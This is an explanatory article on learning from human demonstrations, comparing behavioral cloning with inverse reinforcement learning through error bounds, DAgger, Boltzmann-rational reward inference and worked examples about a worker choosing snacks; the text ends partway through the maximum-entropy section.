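# Behavioral cloning and inverse reinforcement learning: two ways to learn from human demonstrations

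## What demonstrations record, and two ways to learn from them

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a skill from records of someone performing it. Engineers use it for tasks that people find easier to show than to specify. A driver can follow a winding road without being able to write down the rule she steers by. A programmer trying to write that rule would have to decide, among other things, how many seconds of delay a smoother turn is worth. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) add in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* that demonstrating a task can also be safer than letting a robot learn by trial and error.

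The demonstrator is the person whose recorded behavior the system learns from. Two methods dominate the field, and both can start from the same recordings. Behavioral cloning trains a system to do what the demonstrator did. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the demonstrator's goal and then looks for a good way to achieve it. In *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) describe the difference as asking "how" an expert solves a task versus "why" the expert behaves that way.

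### What is in a demonstration, and what is missing

A demonstration is a sequence s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on, where each s is a situation the demonstrator faced and each a is the action they took in it. For a driver, the situation might be the view through the windshield and the car's speed, and the action might be the angle of the steering wheel. Many methods ignore the order of events and keep only the pairs (s, a). Some recordings, such as ordinary video, show how situations changed but not which actions changed them. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis call these "observations" and reserve "demonstrations" for data that include the actions.

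Someone has to decide what to include in the description of the situation. Gammelli and colleagues warn that recordings often contain a lot of information irrelevant to the task. Recordings can also miss something the demonstrator reacted to, such as a horn behind the car, because no sensor picked it up.

A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation, written π(a | s). A demonstration is only a sample of the demonstrator's policy. In an example from Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, a car is at a crossroads, and the learner sees that the expert chose to turn right but not that the expert had, say, an 80% chance of doing so. The learner can estimate those probabilities only when the same situation comes up many times, or when situations are similar enough to pool.

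Even a very long recording doesn't include the demonstrator's goals and beliefs or show which actions were mistakes. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives an example on a small grid of streets and restaurants. A walker named Beth takes a long route to a vegetarian café, although a shorter one runs past a doughnut shop. Perhaps she wants to eat at the café and knows that she would give in if she passed the doughnuts. Perhaps she set out for a noodle shop, not knowing that it was closed, and the café was her second choice. She may like long walks, or she may have picked her route carelessly. All four explanations fit the same steps, but they differ on what Beth wants, what she believes and whether she made a mistake.

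Evans and colleagues also describe a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict this person's smoking very well and still be wrong about what the person values. If the smoker's own account is right, each cigarette is a systematic error, one that goes in the same direction each time. A driver whose hand twitches on the wheel makes random errors, which scatter around the best action over many repetitions. A recording shows a twitch, a cigarette and a considered choice in the same way, as actions that followed situations.

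### Behavioral cloning

Behavioral cloning fits a policy directly to the demonstrator's recorded actions. The engineer treats the demonstrator's action in each situation as the correct answer and adjusts a model until its answers match, producing a policy called a clone. Developers of language models use the same method in supervised fine-tuning, where they train a model to reproduce example answers. In that case, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next piece of text.

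An early instance is ALVINN, short for Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network, which Dean Pomerleau built at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s to steer a converted Chevrolet van. The first version, described in *ALVINN*, had no demonstrator. Pomerleau trained the network on 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads, each paired with the steering that would bring the van to the center of the road. He mentioned learning from a human driver only as a next step he hoped to take. The pictures took about six hours of computing to produce, and a network trained on gentle curves handled sharp ones badly.

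By 1990, when he published *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau was training the network in real time. His *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes the procedure most fully. A person drove the van at about four miles an hour for about five minutes. The network received a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels and learned to output the direction the person was steering at that moment. It was tiny by later standards, with five units between the image and the 30 possible steering directions. Afterwards it could drive the van at its top speed of 20 miles an hour, including on stretches of road it had not been trained on. Pomerleau trained separate networks for a dirt track, a bicycle path, a suburban street and a two-lane highway.

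The human driver occasionally steered the wrong way for a moment, so Pomerleau had the program throw out some of its stored examples at random to keep the bad ones from accumulating. This helps when the driver's errors are brief and rare, but if the driver always kept too close to the edge of the road, the clone would still learn to do the same.

The networks drove the van for up to half a mile, until the road ended or the van reached a difficult intersection. The right way to steer at an intersection depends on where the driver is going, and a camera image of the road doesn't show the destination. Pomerleau was working on separate components, with a map and a route planner, to decide which way to turn.

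### Inverse reinforcement learning

A reward function, written R(s, a), assigns a numerical score to each action a in each situation s, and represents what someone is trying to achieve. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward function and an algorithm searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. IRL infers the reward function from behavior.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, posed the problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998). He and Andrew Ng then treated it mathematically in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), defining the task as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". They meant it for teaching machines skilled behavior and for finding out what reward a natural system, such as an animal, is pursuing. Two of their three algorithms required the demonstrator's entire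 policy, while the third, meant for more realistic cases, worked from a limited set of recorded trajectories.

Ng and Russell faced the problem that many reward functions fit the same behavior. A function that assigns zero reward to everything fits any behavior, because all policies then do equally well. They addressed this by preferring reward functions under which the demonstrator's policy outperforms other policies by as much as possible.

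Ng and Russell argued for learning the reward function instead of copying the policy because the reward function is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a line quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. Gammelli and colleagues illustrate the point with a robot that must cross a city quickly after studying an expert's routes. A cloned policy learns to turn right at a particular corner, and it may fail at a corner the expert never visited. An IRL system might learn that the expert favors roads with high speed limits and few stop signs, and could then plan good routes through streets the recordings don't include. The robot may also have a different body or different abilities from the expert's, so the expert's actions could be wrong for it even though the goal is the same.

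The argument depends on inferring the right goal. Suppose the expert avoided a fast road because she wrongly believed it was closed. A clone would copy the detour in that one place, while an IRL system could infer that she dislikes roads of that kind and avoid them all over the city.

### The human-model problem

Ng and Russell assume in their definition that the expert's behavior is "optimal", meaning that she always does what is best for her goals. If so, her actions are good evidence of those goals. But people do not always act this way, and Ng and Russell listed suboptimal behavior as an important problem for later work.

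Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, supplied a useful vocabulary for the difficulty. They use "planner" for whatever stands between a person's reward function and the person's policy. The planner is the process, rational or not, that turns goals into behavior, and it includes every bias, bad habit and limit on foresight the person has. In symbols, with p for the planner,

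p(R) = π.

An observer with enough data can learn the policy π, but not the reward function R or the planner p behind it. Inferring R from π is like trying to find the first of two numbers knowing only that their product is 12. It could be 3 if the second is 4, or 2 if the second is 6. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. For example, a person who eats doughnuts may love them and be good at getting what she wants, or she may hate them and be very bad at avoiding them.

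So an IRL system needs a planner before it can begin, and its designer has to assume one. The simplest assumption is that people choose optimally. Boltzmann rationality, a popular softer assumption, is that people choose better actions more often than worse ones but don't always choose the best. Both are human models, meaning assumptions or learned representations, stated or not, of how people choose, judge or want. The human-model problem is that learning what people want from what they do requires an assumption about how wants lead to actions, and that assumption may be wrong. Misspecification is a mismatch between the process a method assumes and the process that produced the data. Its effect is measured by regret, the reward lost by following a policy instead of the best one.

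More data will not solve the problem. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a thought experiment in which we have unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any possible series of experiences. The task is to find a reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano called this the "easy" version of the problem and judged it wide open. We could use the table to predict anything the person would do, but it doesn't mark which actions are mistakes.

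How much this matters depends on the task. Christiano grants that a simple account of human error is good enough in narrow domains, where people behave more or less rationally, such as driving from one point to another. He doubts that it would be good enough for designing a city or running a company. People constantly infer what others want, and they often agree about who is acting against their own interests. Armstrong and Mindermann think this shows that people share assumptions they did not get from observation, and that someone would have to supply those assumptions to a machine.

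Behavioral cloning appears to avoid all of this, since copying a policy does not require splitting it into a goal and a planner. That is a large part of its appeal to people who would rather not build a theory of human psychology into their systems.

### A worker buys a snack

A small invented example lets us compare the two methods by hand. A worker buys a snack on 100 evenings, choosing between a doughnut and a salad each time. On 100 mornings, the same worker orders ahead for the evening from the same two options.

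| Situation | Doughnut | Salad |
|---|---|---|
| Evening, buying on the spot | 80 | 20 |
| Morning, ordering ahead for the evening | 10 | 90 |

The worker is the demonstrator, the two rows are the situations and the two columns are the actions. The record contains nothing else, so it includes no information about how hungry the worker was, about health or money, or about whether the worker was pleased with the choice afterwards.

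The numbers are made up, but a real study used a similar setting. In *Predicting Hunger* (1998), Read and van Leeuwen asked people to choose between fruit and junk food that they would receive a week later. They found that how hungry people were when they chose significantly affected what they picked.

Suppose someone has only these 200 choices from which to build a system that buys the worker's snacks. Which of the two methods would assume more about the worker? How would each go wrong if some of the choices were mistakes? Would a system that only imitated the worker avoid modeling a human, or would it contain a model that is harder to see?

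## How to clone a policy

The worker's 200 snack choices are enough to train a clone by hand. Engineers follow the same steps with far more data to train a robot arm or a language model.

### From recordings to a policy

The engineer first cuts the recordings into pairs (s, a), which gives 200 pairs for the snack buyer. They then choose which features of each situation the clone will receive as inputs. In the snack record, the only feature is the time of day.

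The next choice is the policy class, the set of policies that training searches. For the snack buyer, it could be every rule that sets one probability of buying a doughnut in the evening and another in the morning. For a neural network, it is every policy that some setting of its weights can produce.

Training picks the policy in this class that makes the recorded actions most probable. In practice that usually means minimizing the log loss, which Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, write as

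L(π) = Σᵢ Σₕ log(1 / π(aᵢₕ | sᵢₕ)).

Here i counts the recordings and h counts the steps within each one. An action adds nothing to the loss if the policy gave it a probability of 1, about 0.7 if the probability was 0.5, and about 4.6 if it was 0.01. The loss is infinite if the policy gives zero probability to any of the demonstrator's actions. Language models learn to predict the next piece of text using the same formula.

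Let p be the clone's probability of buying a doughnut in the evening. The worker bought 80 doughnuts and 20 salads, so the evening loss is

80 log(1/p) + 20 log(1/(1 − p)).

Setting the derivative to zero gives 80/p = 20/(1 − p), so p = 0.80. The same calculation for the morning gives 0.10. With log loss and a flexible enough policy class, the clone's probabilities match the demonstrator's frequencies.

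If the engineer now leaves out the time of day, all 200 choices are pooled into 90 doughnuts and 110 salads, and the clone outputs a doughnut probability of 0.45 both morning and evening. The average loss per choice rises from 0.413 to 0.688. Always outputting 0.5 would give a loss of 0.693, so dropping one input has removed nearly everything the clone could have learned.

A simpler loss would count how often the clone's choice differs from the worker's. The policy that minimizes this count buys a doughnut every evening, which doesn't match the worker's choice on the 20 evenings with a salad. Log loss trains the policy to choose salad as often as the worker did, and the engineer can decide later what to do about those salads.

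That decision comes when the clone has to act. If it draws at random from its probabilities, it will buy a doughnut on about 80 evenings in 100, as the worker did. If it always takes the most probable action, it will buy a doughnut every evening and a salad every morning, though the worker was not that consistent. Always taking the most probable action is sensible if the evening salads were slips, but not if the worker likes variety. Developers of language models face the same choice and usually handle it with a setting called temperature, which controls how random the output is.

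Steering angles and joint movements vary continuously, so an engineer must also choose how the clone will output them. One way is to cut the range into bins and treat each bin as a separate action, much as Pomerleau's van had 30 steering directions. Another is to use a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into an action over several passes. Most robot developers also use action chunking, in which the clone predicts several actions from one observation and carries out some or all of them before it uses a new observation.

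### Why small errors compound

Unlike the snack clone's purchases, a driving clone's actions affect the situations it faces next. If it steers slightly too far left, the car moves toward the edge of the road, where a careful human driver rarely went. The clone has few examples from there, so its next action is more likely to be wrong as well.

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved a limit on how much damage this can do. Let T be the number of steps in the task, called the horizon, and let ε be the average probability that the clone departs from the demonstrator's action in situations the demonstrator visits. Each step costs between 0 and 1, and J is the expected total cost.

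The chance that the clone departs at least once in T steps is at most Tε. Until it does, it meets the same situations as the demonstrator and pays the same cost. After that, assume the worst, a cost of 1 at every remaining step, of which there are at most T. Multiplying the chance by the cost gives

J(clone) ≤ J(demonstrator) + T²ε.

With an error of 0.01 and 100 steps, the extra cost could be as high as 100² × 0.01 = 100. That is also the highest cost possible in the task, so even if a clone agrees with the demonstrator 99% of the time, the bound doesn't rule out failure at every step.

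The derivation overestimates the number of mistakes, but a more careful calculation still gives many. Suppose the clone has a 1% chance of leaving the road at each of 100 steps and can never get back. It leaves the road in 63% of runs and spends an average of 37 steps off it. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example from sequence prediction whose formula gives about 29 mistakes for the same numbers. If the 100 decisions had no effect on one another, the expected number of mistakes would be 1.

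*Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification* (2019) adapts the proof to tasks with a single cost at the end, such as success or failure, and gets a bound of Tε. This bound is no more reassuring here, since Tε is 1, which is also the highest possible cost.

Compounding errors are easy to miss in testing because the usual test compares the clone's predictions with recordings held back from training, which contain only situations the demonstrator reached. A clone can score well on these recordings and still drive off the road. Detecting the problem requires running the clone, preferably for different lengths of time, to see whether its total error grows faster than the number of steps.

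### Correcting the clone in its own situations

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The engineer trains a first clone on ordinary demonstrations and lets it run. The demonstrator then labels each situation the clone got into with the action they would have taken. The engineer adds these situation-action pairs to the existing data, trains a new clone on all of it and repeats, finally keeping the clone that performs best in validation. For a driving clone, the new pairs would include views from the edge of the road, labeled with the steering that leads back to the center.

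This gives a better bound. Let ε now be the clone's error in situations that the clone itself visits. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. Imagine a run in which the clone acts for the first t steps and the demonstrator finishes. Letting the clone act for one step more changes a single action, which is wrong with average probability ε and costs at most u when it is. It takes T such changes to get from a run by the demonstrator to a run by the clone, so

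J(clone) ≤ J(demonstrator) + uTε.

With the same error of 0.01 and 100 steps, the extra cost is at most 1 if u is 1, and at most 5 if a mistake takes five steps to repair. Ross and colleagues point out that u can be as large as T, for instance when a car goes over a cliff. The bound is then 100, the same as without the corrections.

An error of 0.01 is also harder to reach under DAgger, since the clone must do well in a wider range of situations. The demonstrator has to stay available for repeated rounds of labeling, which Foster and colleagues note can be expensive or impossible. The labeling is easier to arrange when the demonstrator is another program. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) applies DAgger to language-model agents, with a teacher policy labeling the situations the student reaches.

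### What log loss changes

For more than a decade, the T² bound was a standard argument for preferring methods like DAgger to plain cloning. Foster and colleagues showed that much of the difference came from how researchers had measured the clone's error.

The older analysis counts mismatches at single steps. With n demonstrations, it can guarantee a per-step error that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Longer recordings don't improve this guarantee because the steps within a recording depend on one another, so the chance that the policy departs from the demonstrator somewhere in the task can still grow with the horizon.

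Log loss can be read differently. Adding up the logarithms over a recording gives the logarithm of the probability of its whole sequence of actions, so minimizing the sum fits entire episodes. Foster and colleagues used this to show that the chance of a departure anywhere in an episode shrinks in proportion to 1/n, however long the episode is. Since the clone and the demonstrator meet the same situations until the first departure, this chance is the same whichever of them is acting. For a demonstrator who always takes the same action in the same situation, they proved that with probability at least 1 − δ,

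J(demonstrator) − J(clone) ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n.

In this formula, J is expected total reward, R is the highest possible total reward in an episode, and |Π| is the number of policies in the class. The formula does not include the horizon, so for a class of a million policies, 1,400 demonstrations limit the loss to about a tenth of R with 95% confidence, whether the task has 100 steps or 10,000.

The result holds only if the policy class contains the demonstrator's policy, the size of the class does not grow with the horizon, and R stays fixed. The size condition is roughly met when one network uses the same weights at every step. With a separate rule for each step, the bound depends on the horizon again. In a task with a reward of up to 1 at every step, R equals the horizon, so the bound grows linearly, as DAgger's does at its best.

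The guarantee is weaker when demonstrators vary their actions, as the snack buyer does. The error then shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, and in tasks that give a reward at every step, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the horizon. Foster and colleagues also proved that, under their conditions, no method that consults the demonstrator during training can beat log-loss cloning across all policy classes.

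These results are consistent with Ross and Bagnell's bound, which limits how much performance a policy can lose for a given per-step error. Foster and colleagues describe how small that error becomes when training goes well.

Their experiments mostly agree with the theory. The clone's losses did not grow significantly with the horizon in a simulated walking task and an Atari game, but they did in a task that required closing a string of brackets in the right order. The researchers attribute this growth to longer strings needing a more complex policy, and therefore a larger policy class.

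Methods that correct the learner still often beat plain cloning. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the gap to noise in the demonstrators' actions, whereas the theorem assumes an expert whose actions are free of noise. The theorem also assumes that actions are discrete and that the policy class contains the demonstrator's policy, and both assumptions often fail.

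### Continuous actions

The guarantee for log loss depends on the clone exactly matching the demonstrator's actions. This is possible when the actions are words, but a clone will almost never match a steering angle exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proved that without exact matches, errors can grow exponentially with the horizon.

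They proved this for systems that seem easy to control, in which the effects of any disturbance fade exponentially fast. The proof uses two such systems, each with its own demonstrator, whose policy works well in that system but makes the other unstable. The recordings don't contain enough information to tell which system the clone is in. Applying no control would be safe in both but would imitate the demonstrators poorly. A clone that imitates well enough makes one of the systems unstable, and small errors then grow large. In a simulation based on this construction, applying no control eventually did better than every learned policy.

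The theorem covers clones that are smooth and either deterministic or random in a simple way. It applies to any method that learns only from the recordings, including IRL without further access to the environment. But it describes a worst case, and the walking task in which Foster and colleagues saw no growth also had continuous actions. Simchowitz and colleagues found that diffusion models reduced the problem in their simulation and that action chunking reduced it further. They also proved that plain cloning works if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of situations. If disturbances can grow by themselves, no method that learns only from recordings can avoid exponential growth in every case.

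Later work has concentrated on these remedies. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies chunking alongside more varied demonstrations. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026), Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues tested the usual explanations for chunking on 90 robot tasks. A policy that chose one action at a time, but based it on an older observation, did as well as chunking or better, so committing to a sequence did not explain chunking's benefit on those tasks. In other settings the delay did not fully explain the benefit, and combining predictions made with different delays helped further.

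Binning actions also makes log loss usable again, since a clone can match a bin exactly. Cao and Xie (2026) proved in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* that the error from rounding actions to bins grows only polynomially with the horizon if the system is stable and the binned policy changes smoothly from one situation to the next. More data won't remove the rounding error, because the clone still carries out the bin's representative action instead of the demonstrator's.

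### When the demonstrator saw more than the clone

A clone can fail even if the demonstrator never makes a mistake. Suppose the worker has good reasons for wanting doughnuts in the evening and salads in the morning. The clone that doesn't receive the time of day will still output 0.45. That is the correct prediction given its inputs, and another 10,000 purchases in the same proportions wouldn't change it.

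The same thing happens to robots that learn from a better-informed teacher. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) describes a robot that retrieves objects from a pile while seeing only part of the scene, though its teacher has the full state of the simulation. Two states that look identical to the robot may need different pushes, so it can't choose the right action from the current view alone. The robot therefore also receives its past observations and a plan computed from the starting scene.

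Sometimes a clone also needs past observations. Lazzati and colleagues found that they could predict human demonstrators' actions best from an observation 10 steps old rather than the current one. People take time to react, so a clone that receives only the current observation lacks what they were reacting to. Adding history has a drawback, since a clone that receives its own last steering angle can predict most of the next ones just by repeating it.

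A language model may lack knowledge that its demonstrator had. The textbook chapter *Learning from imitation* describes a person who rarely asks about common knowledge. A model trained on that person's conversations learns to ask just as rarely, even about things it doesn't know. Instead, it invents facts and states them as confidently as true ones. The chapter reports this failure in GPT-2 and GPT-3.

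If a clone is missing an input, its loss stays high on both training and held-out recordings, and neither more data nor a larger model lowers it. The same thing happens if the demonstrator really does choose at random. To tell the two cases apart, an engineer can group the errors by features that were left out. For example, the clone that picks a doughnut with probability 0.45 gets the total right, 90 doughnuts in 200 purchases, but its probability is 35 percentage points too low in the evening and 35 too high in the morning. If adding a feature lowers the held-out loss, that feature was missing.

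The simplest repair is to record the feature and add it to the inputs. If the clone's sensors can't detect it, the demonstrator can work by remote control through those sensors, acting only on information the clone will have. Asking the worker to correct the 0.45 clone would not help, because the corrections would again be mostly doughnuts in the evening and mostly salads in the morning, and the inputs would still not distinguish evening from morning.

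Some hidden factors are harder to deal with. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) distinguishes factors the expert can see from noise that affects both the situation and the recorded action. For example, a gust of wind might move an aircraft and jolt the pilot's hand. A clone could learn the jolt as if it were part of the pilot's skill. If such noise persists from step to step, the recordings alone may not be enough to separate it from what the pilot intended.

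### When the clone cannot do what the demonstrator did

Even with every relevant input, the clone may be unable to reproduce the behavior because its network is too small or its body too slow. In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, Christiano describes a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and knocks the pile over the other 5%. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over exactly as the person does. By many natural measures of similarity, its best imitation is to knock them over every time.

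Log loss can lead to the same result. If the robot can't produce a three-second stack, no policy can improve its score on the 95% of examples that show one. The remaining 5% show the pile collapsing, and a policy that always makes it collapse fits them best. A slow, successful stack doesn't improve the score, because the person never demonstrated one. A clone trained on individual movements might instead attempt the fast stack and drop the blocks.

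Compounding errors also return when a policy class is too limited to contain the demonstrator's policy. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) showed in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that even if some policy in the class comes close to the demonstrator over a whole episode, log-loss training may select another whose distance from the demonstrator is larger by a factor that grows with the horizon. They proved that any training objective that adds up a loss for each step, including those that methods like DAgger use, has this weakness in the worst case. Another kind of estimator avoids it in principle, but takes too much computation to be practical.

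An engineer can check for limited capacity by training a larger model on the same pairs with the same inputs. If the held-out loss falls, the smaller model's capacity was limiting the clone. To check for a robot's physical limits, the engineer has to measure task success separately, because the block-stacking robot would get its best imitation score without ever completing a stack.

If the network is the problem, the obvious remedy is a larger model. Otherwise, the demonstrator can show something the clone can imitate, such as stacking slowly. *Global overview of Imitation Learning* (Attia and Dayan, 2018) describes a version of DAgger that uses this idea. A coach labels situations with actions that are easier to learn and almost as good as the expert's, then gradually raises the standard. Corrections can also help in particular cases, despite the worst-case limit. Foster and colleagues constructed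 a two-step task in which the demonstrator's first action is very hard to imitate, but any mistake is easy to repair at the second step. A clone that learns only from recordings needs a great many of them to get the first action right, while DAgger can learn the repair without imitating the first action well. Christiano suggests having the robot maximize either a rater's score for how well it reproduced the intended behavior or a reward inferred from what the person was trying to do.

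## How to infer a reward

Inferring a reward, as Christiano suggested for the block-stacking robot, takes five steps. The engineer chooses a model of the environment, the features the reward can depend on, and a planner. The system then searches for the reward under which that planner reproduces the recordings. Finally, it searches for a policy that maximizes this reward.

### From recordings to a reward

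The model of the environment is usually a Markov decision process, or MDP. It lists the possible situations, called states, and the actions available in each. It also gives the probability P(s′ | s, a) that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes a reward that arrives t steps from now worth γᵗ times as much as the same reward received immediately.

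Roads are a convenient case because a map supplies most of the model. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) studied taxi drivers in Pittsburgh using an MDP with more than 300,000 road segments as states and 900,000 moves between segments as actions.

A feature is a number that describes a state or an action. The simplest reward is a weighted sum of features,

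R(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + … + wₖφₖ(s, a),

so the search only has to find the weights. Ziebart and colleagues used 22 features covering the type of road, its speed, its number of lanes and the kind of turn. The search can't find a preference that the features don't express. If a driver avoids a street because of its potholes and there is no feature for potholes, the weights will put the avoidance down to something else about the street, such as its speed.

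The search uses a planner to turn each candidate reward into a predicted policy, then compares that policy with the recordings. The last step, which computes the machine's own policy from the inferred reward, can use a different planner, because an engineer who assumes that the demonstrator chose carelessly will usually still want the machine to choose well.

### A doughnut worth a detour

The worker's 100 evening purchases are simple enough to go through by hand. Each purchase is a single choice with no later consequences, so the model of the environment is trivial. Each snack gets its own reward. If the planner is Boltzmann-rational, the probability of a snack is proportional to exp(βR), and dividing one probability by the other gives

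π(doughnut) / π(salad) = exp(β(R(doughnut) − R(salad))).

The worker bought 80 doughnuts and 20 salads, so the ratio is 4 and the difference in reward is ln 4 / β. The doughnut's reward exceeds the salad's by 1.39 if β = 1 and by 0.69 if β = 2. Both answers predict that the worker buys a doughnut exactly 80% of the time, so another thousand evenings in the same proportions would not favor either.

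Suppose the system is next to a salad bar, and making a detour to fetch a doughnut reduces its reward by 1. With β = 1, the doughnut's reward is 1.39 higher than the salad's, so the system makes the detour. With β = 2, the difference is only 0.69, so the system buys the salad. An engineer who sets β = 1 because it is a convenient default is therefore deciding whether the system makes the detour, without any evidence about detours.

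The purchases determine only the product of β and the difference in reward. The conflict arises because someone set the penalty for the detour separately. If the recordings also showed the worker deciding whether to walk for a doughnut, the search could infer the penalty for walking using the same β. If the worker made the trip half the time, the gain and the penalty would have to be equal, whatever β was.

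The choice of features matters here too. With β = 1, the inferred reward in the mornings is ln 9 = 2.20 higher for the salad than for the doughnut. If the reward can depend on the snack but not on the time of day, a single difference in reward has to fit all 90 doughnuts and 110 salads. The salad's reward is then only 0.20 higher, and the planner predicts doughnuts 45% of the time, as does the clone that didn't receive the time of day.

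### Rewards that make the demonstrator optimal

In most tasks an action also affects what happens later. Ng and Russell turned their assumption of an optimal demonstrator into constraints on the reward. Suppose the reward depends only on the state and we know the demonstrator's whole policy π. A state's value is the total discounted reward the demonstrator can expect from there, with discount factor γ. Let R be the list of rewards, V the list of values, and Pπ the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy. Then V = R + γPπV, so V = (I − γPπ)⁻¹R.

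The policy is optimal if no other action leads to better states on average. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives this condition from the standard equation for optimal behavior. Writing Pₐ for the transition probabilities when the person takes action a everywhere, it becomes

(Pπ − Pₐ)(I − γPπ)⁻¹R ≥ 0

in every state and for every action a. These inequalities are linear in R, so ordinary linear programming can handle them.

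For example, suppose a person in the hall always walks to the kitchen and then stays there. V(kitchen) − V(hall) equals R(kitchen) − R(hall), so the constraints reduce to R(kitchen) ≥ R(hall). From this behavior we can infer that the kitchen is at least as good as the hall, but not how much better it is, or whether it is better at all.

Course slides from Brown University (2024) list two additions to Ng and Russell's rule of choosing the reward that gives the demonstrator the widest margin over the alternatives. A bound on the rewards keeps the margin from growing without limit, and a penalty on their total size favors rewards that are zero in most states. With a bound of 1 and no penalty, the kitchen gets a reward of 1 and the hall gets −1. The size of these rewards comes from the engineer's choice of bound, since the demonstration shows only that the person walked to the kitchen.

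The assumption that people always choose optimally fits inconsistent behavior badly. A worker who always picked the better snack would buy both kinds only if they were equally good. The constraints would therefore require the doughnut and the salad to have the same reward, which wouldn't explain why the worker bought four times as many doughnuts.

### Matching what the demonstrator achieves

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to perform as well as the demonstrator without knowing the true reward. They add up the discounted features a policy can expect to collect,

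μ(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗφ(sₜ)],

and call the result its feature expectations. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the policy's value is w · μ(π). Two policies whose feature expectations lie within ε of each other must then have values within ε of each other, for any weights whose length is at most 1. It is enough to match the demonstrator's feature expectations, whichever weights are the true ones.

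The algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy. It finds the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. If that margin is at most ε, it stops. Otherwise it computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the list and searches for new weights. At the end, the engineer either picks a policy by inspection or has the computer pick one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that make the average features match the demonstrator's.

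Abbeel and Ng proved that the algorithm reaches this point with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of demonstrations is at least

2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ),

where k is the number of features. With 15 features, this comes to about 19,000 demonstrations for performance within a tenth of the highest possible total reward, with 95% confidence. That many are sufficient but may be far more than necessary. In a highway simulator with 15 features, Abbeel and Ng used a single two-minute demonstration for each of five driving styles. They ran the algorithm for 30 iterations, picked a policy by inspection and judged that it reproduced the style every time.

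Most of the weights made sense. A collision had a weight of −0.077 for a careful driver and +0.234 for one who was trying to hit other cars. A third driver stayed in the middle lane and hit any cars in the way. The weight on collisions for this driver was slightly positive, at 0.009, although the driver was not trying to hit cars. The guarantee covers only the policy's performance, not the weights.

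Abbeel and Ng compared their IRL method with three simple imitators on a 128-by-128 grid. IRL needed far fewer demonstrations to approach the expert's performance. But they had given it the transition probabilities and features that could express the true reward, while the most literal imitator moved at random whenever it reached a square that wasn't in the demonstrations.

### Maximum entropy and the soft Bellman equation

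Many different mixtures of behavior can match the same feature expectations. Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with the highest entropy, a measure of randomness, so that the model would not favor any path for reasons the features don't supply. When actions have certain outcomes, this gives

P(path) ∝ exp(total reward of the path).

Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a path's probability by about 2.7. This is Boltzmann rationality applied to whole paths, with β set to 1.

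To train the weights, the algorithm compares the demonstrator's average features with those the model predicts. If drivers cover five miles of highway per trip and the model predicts three, the algorithm raises the weight on highway miles. Training stops when the averages agree.

There are too many paths to list one by one, so the algorithm works backward from the end of the task. In later versions of the method, it solves the soft Bellman equation. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a form equivalent to

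Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ(s, a))

π(a | s) = exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s))).

The sum in the first line runs over next states, and the one in the second runs over actions. Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a now and continuing with the same planner. In the ordinary Bellman equation, V(s) is the largest Q(s, a). The logarithm replaces that with a softened maximum, which approaches the ordinary one as β grows. The computer starts with a guess for V and applies the first two lines repeatedly until the values settle. A forward pass then follows the resulting policy from the starting state to compute the expected number of visits to each state, which gives the predicted features.

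If β = 1 for the evening snack, and the salad has a reward of 0 and the doughnut 1.39, the soft value of the evening is log(1 + 4) = 1.61, which is more than the doughnut's reward. This value is the sum of the average reward, 1.11, and the entropy of the choice, 0.50.

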